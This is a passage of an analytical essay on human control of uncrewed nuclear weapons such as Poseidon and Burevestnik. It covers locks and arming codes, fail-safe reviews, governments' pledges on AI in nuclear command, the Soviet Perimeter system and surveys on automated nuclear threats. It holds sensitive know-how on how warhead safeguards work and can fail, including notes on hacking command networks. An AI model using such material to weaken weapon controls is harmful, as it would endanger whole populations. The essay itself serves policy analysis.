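If leaders ordered an attack because of a false warning, they could discover the mistake from radar, telephone calls or the absence of explosions, without hearing from the vehicle. If the vehicle's navigation failed, they would need a report from it or a sighting by someone else. A link that only carries orders to the vehicle could therefore help with a mistaken launch, but would do little about a navigation fault that the vehicle can't report.

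Training staff to recall a nuclear weapon would be possible but difficult. They might never use the procedure in their whole careers, so boredom could be an even worse problem than it was for the Patriot crews. They would have to practise with false data and unexpected faults. They would also need to know exactly how the vehicle would respond to each order, since the Patriot battalion fired a missile by sending an order meant only to prepare one.

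Poseidon and Burevestnik seem least able to meet the switch condition. If Soviet leaders had believed the 1983 alarm and sent a torpedo like Poseidon across the Atlantic, they would have learned of their mistake within half an hour. The torpedo would still have had about three days to travel, with no known way to call it back.

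## Locks, codes and limits: designs meant to keep people in control

Leaders would not need to call such a torpedo back if it could not explode without a second code, sent only when the torpedo was most of the way across the Atlantic. If they had launched it on a false alarm, they would never send the code. This is the best reply to Hagerott and other critics of uncrewed nuclear weapons. It does not depend on advanced software or a radio that always works, because the weapon stays harmless until someone arms it. American engineers have been building warheads on that principle for about sixty years.

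### How the United States locks its warheads

In the 1950s, little besides guards stopped someone with an American nuclear weapon from using it. Late in 1960, members of Congress and a weapons scientist toured NATO bases in Europe. At one, they saw a single American sentry with a rifle guarding an ally's nuclear-armed fighter planes. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

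A *permissive action link* is a lock in or attached to a weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without a code held elsewhere. A rogue general or hostile army that seized the weapon would still need the code.

A code lock doesn't protect against accidents. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, which set off most of the arming steps in one of its two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who reviewed the accident years later concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

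Later designs protect against accidents differently, as the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes. Engineers enclose the parts that trigger the explosion in a barrier that keeps out electricity and has two gates. One gate opens only on a signal that shows human intent. The weapon may not store this signal, so a person has to enter it. The other gate opens only when sensors detect the motion expected of the weapon on its way to a target. The gates might eventually fail in a fire or a crash, so the designers make sure that another part, which the warhead can't work without, fails first.

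Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each person present must know the task well enough to notice if another does something wrong. Some weapons also have a device that lets a person disable the warhead without an explosion, and some disable themselves if anyone tampers with them.

The department requires the chance of a premature nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in ordinary conditions, and below one in a million in any credible accident. Nobody can confirm these limits by testing, since showing with 95% confidence that a weapon meets the accident limit would take about three million crash tests without a failure. Engineers can show that a single gate is reliable only to about one failure in a thousand, so they fit two.

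No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, although the Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, and the weapons' conventional explosives went off in several of them. It is hard to say how much these devices contributed to that record. Most of the accidents happened before the two-gate design arrived in the late 1970s, and there have been fewer since bombers stopped flying with nuclear weapons in 1968.

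The armed services have not always wanted locks on their nuclear weapons. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said the Air Force set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. The Navy kept externally controlled locks off its missile submarines throughout the Cold War. An old article for the Naval Submarine League accuses supporters of the locks of inventing stories about captains blowing up the world and of not understanding the "special trust and confidence" placed in officers.

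In 1992 an outside review, the Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction Commission, recommended that US submarine crews should need a message from outside the boat before they could launch. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, agreed, and President Clinton later made it a presidential order. According to another article for the Naval Submarine League, the Navy had successfully argued against such a device for years, and the change came partly because the Cold War had ended. The new system was fully in place by October 1997. Britain's missile submarines reportedly still have no such system.

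Written American rules now address hacking. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) directs the armed forces to prevent unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means", where its *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) called for "adequate security". The 2013 document uses "prevent" to mean making an event less likely, without absolute assurance that it won't happen.

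### Always and never

The Navy had a serious reason to resist, since a lock that stops a mad captain can also stop a sane one with a genuine order. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma. As War on the Rocks explains it, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise, but deterrence is usually thought to require that retaliation be certain even after a surprise attack. According to the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan, another political scientist, thinks political leaders have asked the military commands "to do the impossible".

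A small calculation shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that a weapon has two checks, and that each wrongly accepts a false order 1 time in 1,000. If the checks fail independently, both accept it once in a million times. Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of each check's failures has a cause that defeats both, such as a bad batch of chips or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. With $p=0.001$ and $\beta=0.05$, the chance that both fail is

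$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2=0.00005+0.0000009\approx\frac{1}{20{,}000},$$

which is about 50 times as often. The checks can also block real orders. If each does so 1% of the time, the weapon ignores $1-0.99^2$, or about 2%, of valid orders.

| Arrangement | False order accepted, independent checks | False order accepted, 5% shared causes | Valid orders blocked, independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
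| One check | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Two checks, both must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2% |
| Three checks, all must agree | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 3% |
| Three checks, any two are enough | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 0.03% |

When checks share some causes of failure, requiring a third check to agree adds almost no safety and blocks more real orders. Accepting agreement from any two of the three blocks almost no real orders and is nearly as safe. Designers should therefore make the checks different from one another, with separate chips, power and people, before adding more.

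A planner could accept losing 2% of orders, since missiles break down more often than that. Enemy action is a much bigger problem, because an enemy who destroys the transmitters blocks every valid order at once, and better engineering inside the weapon cannot prevent this. Holland (1988), a retired American admiral, defends the submarines' communications but accepts the principle that crews may not use a strategic weapon without a positive command, which makes the weapon ineffective if communications fail.

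### A vehicle that sets out unable to explode

The American scheme is harder to apply to an uncrewed vehicle. A Minuteman crew gives the signal of human intent by unlocking its missiles shortly before launch. If a vehicle patrols for days before anyone has decided to attack, its owners must either enter that signal in port, which leaves one of the two gates open for the whole voyage, or send it by radio later. The motion sensor probably gives less protection too. A rocket launch produces motion that a weapon would not undergo in a warehouse, but an underwater vehicle on its way to attack moves much as it would on a patrol or a test.

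So control depends mostly on a fresh code that isn't aboard when the vehicle leaves. If communications fail, a vehicle that needs this code can't attack, whereas one that is subject only to a veto can. The veto over a remote vehicle in the previous section worked only 59% of the time when each of its five steps was 90% reliable, so about four in ten mistaken attacks would have gone ahead. With a code, the same unreliable link would stop about four in ten genuine attacks, and a mistaken attack would go ahead only if somebody sent the code. Sending the code at three separate times would get it through 93% of the time if the failures were independent, which they wouldn't be if the transmitter had been destroyed.

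This is a serious loss for a weapon meant for retaliation. To receive the code, Poseidon would also have to come up towards the surface, and Burevestnik would need a satellite or long-wave radio. Stolen codes would still work, and so would real codes sent by leaders who still believed a false warning.

*Expiry of authority* adds a time limit. If permission to attack lapses after four days, nobody has to worry that a forgotten vehicle will attack a month after the war. But a torpedo that needs 77 hours at top speed to cover 10,000 kilometres has only 19 hours to spare. At a quieter 55 km/h, it would be about halfway when its permission ran out. Commanders who want a short limit must therefore run the vehicle faster, which makes it louder and easier to find. The limit also doesn't help if circumstances change on the second day.

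An *area limit* keeps the warhead disarmed outside a region that people chose before departure. After departure, neither commanders nor anyone forging their orders can switch to a target outside that region. The boundary has to allow for navigation error. If the vehicle may be 14 kilometres off course after a slow crossing and the designers leave a margin of three times that, the boundary is uncertain by about 40 kilometres, which in some seas is enough to include part of a neighbouring country.

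Designers can also program the vehicle to shut down if its navigation sources give conflicting positions. This protects well against an inertial unit that fails without warning, the fault that Hagerott fears. But if one of the sources is satellite navigation, it also gives the enemy an easy defence, because false signals broadcast off a threatened port would switch the weapon off. An inertial unit and a chart of the seabed are harder to interfere with. Two inertial units of the same model might drift the same way, and then the vehicle would not detect the error.

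Shutting down safely also requires somewhere safe to stop. A missile in a silo stays there, and an uncrewed bomber can fly home. A torpedo can sink to the seabed with a live reactor and a warhead that somebody may later find. A nuclear-powered cruise missile such as Burevestnik can only keep flying or crash. "Fail-safe" would have to mean that its warhead can't explode, but the reactor would still come down somewhere.

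The easiest measure is to keep learned models out of the arming path. A short conventional program can compare a code, a clock and a position with their limits, and engineers could prove it correct, as the HACMS researchers did for their geofence. Against a fixed target, this does not reduce survivability. Against ships, a learned model might still choose the target after the conventional program had armed the warhead, so the weapon could attack the wrong ship even if the arming program worked correctly.

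A vehicle with all five measures would let its owners decide whether to go through with an attack long after a Minuteman's owners had lost that choice. In that sense, Hagerott is wrong to claim that the technology itself means giving up control. But every measure except the last gives an enemy a new way to make the weapon fail, and nobody outside Russia can say whether Poseidon or Burevestnik has any of the five.

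### Can people decide everything in advance?

Some defenders of autonomous weapons think people can control a machine without a live connection to it, as long as they carefully decided beforehand what it may do. On this view, the machine is a "will-extending" system that carries out people's decisions where and when they can't act themselves.

Psychology gives this view some support. Devitt notes that training can speed up gut reactions but not slow, reflective reasoning. The Patriot crew were in the loop but had only one minute to judge a Tornado jet, and they reasoned badly. Commanders who write an advance control directive have months, expert advice and simulations. Devitt calls the result "command", a form of responsibility that doesn't require constant direct control.

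Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a robotics professor who used to fly fighters for the US Navy, proposes meaningful human *certification* in place of meaningful human control. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it is, and engineers would certify that the weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. Manufacturers would also lose their legal protection from claims over battlefield accidents.

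The article's argument depends on the difference between fixed and moving targets. A Tomahawk missile flies more than a thousand miles to a mapped building and hits it more accurately than a tired pilot would, so a person watching it on the way adds little. Moving targets are harder for both people and machines. In 1994 two American F-15s shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, and one investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. According to the article, learned vision models were even worse in 2019, when one could fail to recognise a school bus lying on its side. Those models have since improved a great deal, but the article's other complaint, that engineers don't know how to predict such mistakes, is less outdated.

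Certification looks feasible for a nuclear weapon aimed at a port, because the port will still be there in three days. But the article also describes a worrying case in which careful preparation failed. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, and a review free of the stress and hurry a pilot faces did not catch the mistake. The bomb then hit the coordinates it had been given. A decision made in advance carries forward its errors as well as its good judgment, and a longer journey leaves more time in which someone might notice an error but be unable to act on it.

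Changed circumstances are harder for a directive to handle than a wrong map. Suppose a government's cities come under nuclear attack, and it sends a torpedo towards a port of the country it blames. A good directive would have a clause for a ceasefire, but it might not cover other changes. A third country may turn out to have fired the missiles, the enemy's leaders may fall and their successors offer to surrender, or the port may fill with refugees and hospital ships. Even if the directive covered all of these, the torpedo would have to detect them, and it can't detect a surrender from a kilometre under water.

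A clause that forbids the vehicle to attack unless people confirm the order does cover all these cases, including the ones nobody imagined. The vehicle then does not need to understand politics, because it will not attack without confirmation. But this confirmation is equivalent to the fresh code, so the weapon is no longer under advance control alone. People make a second decision, knowing what has happened since the first.

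Devitt's medical model is the advance care directive, which makes sense because the patient will be unconscious or confused and can't decide. If the patient wakes up, doctors ask the patient. A torpedo's commanders are awake throughout its voyage and may have changed their minds, but they can't contact it. Doctors can also interpret a directive that fits the situation badly, whereas a conventional arming program can't interpret its instructions. Devitt's example of a slow machine under sensible supervision is the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat whose remote operators rely on a radio link to take over when it has to avoid a collision.

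Deciding in advance does better on responsibility. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, a signed directive or certificate makes tracing easy, since everyone knows whose decision it was. It does much less for tracking, because the vehicle can't respond when the commanders' reasons change. However, Devitt accepts that people aren't morally responsible for outcomes they couldn't have foreseen, so there may be nobody to blame if a signed directive fails for an unforeseeable reason.

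I would have to be very sure of the next three days to rely on such a document.

### Lin's principles and a new round of reviews

None of this says which uses of AI a government should allow in its nuclear forces in the first place. Lin offers five principles for that:

1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command, and "in the loop" is too vague a description of their role.
2. The risks of AI depend on a country's nuclear forces and plans as a whole.
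3. Agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces are unlikely, because nobody could verify them.
4. Each country can reduce the risks from its own AI by restraint.
5. AI could sometimes strengthen human control.

Lin describes a leader who receives one confident recommendation from a fully automated chain of sensors and computers. The leader is technically in the loop, but has no other information to judge the recommendation by. Lin also observes that a country with no vulnerable silo missiles would not need to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous whatever software produced it. More routine uses of AI include flagging worrying changes in the lives of people who handle nuclear weapons and recognising people at the door by their walk.

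The fourth principle is the most useful for an uncrewed vehicle, because Lin turns it into six tests. AI is less risky if mistakes matter little, industry already does something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear truth to compare the output with, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and something independent can limit the damage when the AI fails. The more of these conditions that hold, the better, though Lin doesn't combine them into a score.

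Matching sonar readings to a seabed chart is a fairly suitable task for a learned model, because survey companies do similar work, the position has a right answer, the vehicle can fall back on its inertial unit, and an area limit can catch a large error. Deciding which ship is an aircraft carrier is unsuitable by almost every measure, because mistakes could be catastrophic, nobody ashore can review the answer unless the vehicle reports, and the attack can't proceed without the model. Lin says that an AI system able to launch missiles would be less dangerous if people could disable missiles launched by accident, but makes clear that this is not an argument for building such a system.

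Lin's third principle is too pessimistic when applied to whole weapons. An inspector can't tell from the outside what a computer is running, but a submarine built around giant torpedoes is much easier to recognise, as early observers of Poseidon found.

Restraint still requires a government to know what is in its own systems. In September 2026 Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that governments have only a limited understanding of what theirs contain. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Williams wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out a new generation of these reviews that takes AI into account. Reviewers could once assume that systems mostly behave as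 designed, that human judgement is central and that testers can validate the technology, but these assumptions may no longer hold. Many nuclear officials don't understand the most advanced AI models, and the people who build those models generally don't understand nuclear operations.

The call for reviews comes from an organisation that campaigns on nuclear risk, and it gives no example of an AI fault in a nuclear system that a review would have found. The 1992 commission is still decent evidence for such reviews, because outsiders there won a change that the Navy had resisted for years. For an uncrewed vehicle, reviewers could do the most good by looking for shared causes of failure, such as the code check and the area limit running on the same processor or being written by the same contractor. Testing each check separately would not reveal either problem.

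A review helps only the country that conducts it, and other countries have to take its results on trust. Hruby and Miller recommend publishing research on fail-safe methods for AI as openly as security allows, and doing some of it with other countries. The history of code locks suggests that sharing this work will be awkward. After 2001, American officials considered giving Pakistan these locks, known as permissive action links, but reportedly held back for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials worried that the locks might contain a hidden off switch.

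### Hagerott's alternative: keep people close

Hagerott would rather not depend on codes and software at all. In *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, he proposes shortening the range of nuclear missiles, which would keep a pilot or submarine captain with them for most of the journey. He also remembers a "Get-Home Box" on his ship, a bypass that let sailors steer with simple electrical signals when the advanced electronics failed, but which works only if someone is aboard to use it.

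Limiting a missile's range would shorten the time it flies without a crew to correct errors. A cruise missile at 900 km/h takes 2 hours and 47 minutes to fly 2,500 kilometres, but 33 minutes to fly 500 kilometres, which is about the flight time of a Minuteman. A bomb dropped from 12 kilometres is out of its crew's control for less than a minute. Such a limit would rule out Poseidon, which can travel for days on its own.

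This would make it much harder for submarines to hide. A captain with a 7,000-kilometre missile can hide anywhere within that distance of the target. A range of 1,000 kilometres would leave only about one forty-fifth of that area, and the enemy would know where to search. The United States would also have to give up all 400 of its Minuteman missiles, because none of its silos is close enough to Russia or China. Hagerott doesn't discuss that consequence, though by Lin's second principle it would be an advantage to remove the missiles most likely to be launched on a false warning.

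Firing from close range would also create a danger in the target country. A ballistic missile fired from 1,000 kilometres away arrives in about eight minutes, while one from another continent takes thirty. Hagerott's captain would have more control over the launch, but the target country's leaders would have almost no time to check whether their alarm was real. If they responded by letting computers launch their missiles, a rule meant to keep people in control would have caused that country to give up human control.

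Bombers suit Hagerott's proposal better because they are slow enough to give warning and can turn back. American bomber crews also need an outside code to use their nuclear weapons, so bombers already have both the human crew Hagerott wants and the locks he doesn't want to rely on. The crew can't start a war on their own, and if the radio fails, they can still bring the weapons home.

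## What governments have promised, and why some may want less control

A bomber crew or a fresh arming code keeps people in control only if a government chooses to require it, and governments may decide against them because either could stop an attack they want to carry out. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed the principle that people should control nuclear weapons or decisions to use them. But most of their statements cover only the launch decision, so a government could keep such a promise and still launch a torpedo that nobody can call back.

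### The wording of the pledges

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. Two months earlier Britain had promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", according to the Arms Control Association, which has collected the main pledges.

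American policy has barely changed between presidents. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the actions that inform and carry out a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026 and added "in all cases". Congress has put a narrower version into law. Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The law concerns only AI, so it doesn't cover a computer that could launch missiles by following fixed if-then rules.

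The best-known pledge came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Chinese government made the same point in its own summary. A year later, China went further in a white paper, calling it essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" to prevent unauthorised actions.

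Russia has mostly made its own statements. It told the 2026 NPT review conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders (the English is a machine translation). In an earlier comment to the UN, Russia called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. That objection is fair, but Russia's own phrase "a decisive role" is just as vague.

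In October 2026 an Indian delegate told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan supports meaningful human control over such decisions and has urged every nuclear-weapon state to endorse it. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

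### A UN vote and a year of talks

UN members tried to set a common standard in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding General Assembly resolution of 1 December. They demanded human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons". They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

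According to a United Nations press release, 118 countries voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Britain and France were voting against a text that took note of their own pledge. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, points out that all the nuclear weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained.

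Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American explanation, but it concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general. The US delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The votes suggest that governments prefer to promise human control in their own words and don't want others to define or monitor it. They don't show that any of these governments wants a machine to launch its missiles.

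The 2026 talks have produced little more. At a February summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding pledge on military AI that affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Britain and France signed, but the United States and China did not, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. The NPT review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In June, UN members met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI, their first such meeting under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

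Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September. In its account of the meeting, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", while the United States, in its own account, announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no way to enforce or verify them.

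On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit of all three. The South China Morning Post had reported that their governments were discussing a pledge on human control over nuclear decisions, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which is not a strong source. If they were, the talks failed, because the leaders' joint declaration doesn't mention AI, as the Greek news site Newsbomb noted when it printed the text. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

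On 4 December the parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called for human control. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### What a government could build without breaking its word

The four points of control give a way to compare these promises:

| Promise | Launch decision | Arming | Course | Recall |
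|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes | Probably, as part of "executing" | No | No |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Only on a literal reading | Only on a literal reading |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Yes, where AI is involved | Probably, where AI is involved | No | No |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Yes | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
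| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Partly, through the systems that send codes | No | Partly, through the systems that send orders |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Yes | Probably | No | A person must carry out a decision to stop, but the weapon need not be able to |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The United States can't mean that "executing" a decision includes everything until the weapon explodes, since nobody can steer or recall a Minuteman missile after launch and no American official thinks the missile breaks the pledge. Britain can't mean "at all times" literally either, because all its nuclear weapons are on Trident missiles, which also can't be steered or recalled after launch. China's wording is the broadest, but it doesn't define "relevant" weapons systems, and a torpedo on an authorised mission isn't doing anything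 unauthorised.

Putin would break none of Russia's promises if he ordered a Poseidon across the Atlantic with no way to call it back, or if he kept one on the seabed waiting for his signal. The promises would probably rule out a Poseidon that starts by itself when signals from Moscow stop. They therefore address a machine that decides to start a nuclear war, but hardly cover what critics such as Hagerott fear will happen after a person has decided.

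These promises also allow extensive use of AI before the decision. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces described AI as "now integral" to the command's data analysis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The 2022 paper covers the actions that "inform" a decision, but doesn't specify how much of that work a machine may do.

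### No treaty limits Poseidon or Burevestnik

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* concludes that no formal limits on the two countries' strategic arsenals remain.

New START's limits didn't cover Poseidon or Burevestnik. The treaty counted heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles based on land or submarines, while Poseidon is a torpedo and Burevestnik is a ground-launched cruise missile. Either side could ask to discuss a new kind of weapon, but the other didn't have to agree to limit it.

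The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which Moscow joined, might apply to a Poseidon that waits on the seabed. It bans countries from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. But when the United States ratified the treaty, American officials held that a submarine resting on the bottom was still a ship and didn't break the ban. Russia could make the same argument about a Poseidon because it can move away.

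American officials want a new agreement to cover Russia's "novel" weapons as well as its older ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, but they have not explained what Russia would get in return. In February they met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva and called talks among the five NPT nuclear powers the logical next step, TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* reports. China, whose arsenal is much smaller, replied that expecting it to join three-way talks was not "fair, reasonable or realistic", according to Space War.

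### How Perimeter works

These pledges would be easy to keep if no government had a reason to want less control. The Soviet Union had one in the Cold War. It feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, and it built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to make sure that someone still could. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

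1. Someone turned the system on. Most accounts have the leaders doing this during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion causes.
3. If the readings indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link worked, the leaders kept the decision. If it was dead, the system assumed that they were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.
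5. That official decided. In most accounts the order would then go out from special rockets, which would broadcast it by radio to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

Perimeter therefore automated only the transfer of authority from one group of people to another, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous. It was also much simpler than a learned model that predicts whether an attack is coming, because it only had to detect explosions.

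Such a system can even make a false alarm less dangerous. Leaders who doubt they can retaliate after an attack have a strong reason to launch on a warning, before they know whether it is real. If they trust the official in the bunker to retaliate without them, they can wait to see whether any warheads explode.

But the official would face a harder decision than Petrov did in 1983. Petrov could look at satellite pictures and hear from radar operators, while an official in the bunker might have only the sensor readings and a silent telephone line, and would have good reason to think that everyone who could correct a mistake was dead. If an enemy or an accident cut the link and caused false sensor readings, the decision to launch nuclear weapons could fall to someone who knew almost nothing about what had happened.

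Russia isn't a party to the US–China formula, but Perimeter fits it because a human would make the decision. The system is harder to reconcile with Russia's own promise of strict oversight by its highest leaders, since it is meant for use when those leaders are gone. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said in a newspaper interview that Perimeter was still in service.

### Does the United States need one?

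Adam Lowther proposed an uncrewed nuclear bomber in 2009. In 2019, he and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own dead hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave leaders much less time to respond, so an enemy might think it could destroy American command posts before the president gave an order. Lowther and McGiffin suggested "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to deter such an attack by making retaliation certain.

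The concern about time is reasonable, since a president may already have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond to an attack. Poseidon is an odd example, though, because it takes days to cross an ocean. It would leave no time to respond only if nobody detected it before it exploded, and in that case an AI system watching for an attack would presumably have missed it too.

The remedy also looks worse than the problem. American missile submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so retaliation doesn't have to be fast. It needs a living person with the authority to order it and a message that gets through, and the United States can provide both with more command aircraft, more transmitters and a clear line of succession. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 discussion with two former American officials, opens with the view that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United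 States doesn't. One plausible reason is that Russia relies more on land-based missiles, which are easier to find.

VRYAN, a Soviet computer program from the same period, was supposed to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mostly information that confirmed what they already believed about American aggression, and Schwartz and Horowitz write that its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983. An automatic response system that relied on such estimates could have acted on an exaggerated threat.

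It would also attract hackers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which experienced officers, officials and academics had the option of exploiting a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network, and many did. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that option launched a nuclear attack. These were only games, but they give some reason to think people would exploit such a weakness in a real crisis.

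### Automation as a threat

Perimeter was meant for retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a government could also automate its weapons to get its way.

A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can hit back is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer could make the threat believable in the same way, since a computer won't back down unless someone has programmed it to.

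Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the baseline version, he didn't mention nuclear weapons. Respondents estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether Britain should join in anyway.

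They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat, which came in two forms. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, AI would automatically launch at least one nuclear weapon if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on. Each member of the public saw one form, chosen at random. The MPs, who were far fewer, saw both in random order.

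| Effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under human control | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
| Respondents were more willing to back down | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
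| An accidental launch seemed more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept the decision. With about 400 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is roughly plus or minus five points. The researchers then ran a harder test, removing a sentence that emphasised that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

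Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people. Schwartz and Horowitz report a p-value of about 0.01 for this difference, which suggests that the true effect is very roughly between 2 and 16 points.

The survey results don't consistently support the idea that automation makes people back down by making a threat more believable. The public found automated threats more believable in both surveys but became clearly more willing to back down in only one. The MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threats more believable, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated.

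Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for giving in to a machine. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the results, and the surveys didn't test either.

A leader could get about two thirds of the effect on MPs by making an explicit nuclear threat without automating it. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing Putin's line, an explicit threat under human control raised the average by 0.39 compared with the vague warning, and automation added another 0.18. The drawback was that explicit threats also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament.

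*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the changes "meaningful but modest" and stresses that large shares of both groups did not change their views. It reports an effect on the public's belief of over 13 points, slightly more than in the first survey.

### What an imaginary invasion can't show

Respondents risked nothing by standing firm and had no advisers, allies or public to answer to. Schwartz and Horowitz studied only one country's reaction to one adversary. Almost all the MPs would have no direct say in a nuclear crisis. A real prime minister might also respond in ways the survey left out, such as trying to disable the system before it could fire.

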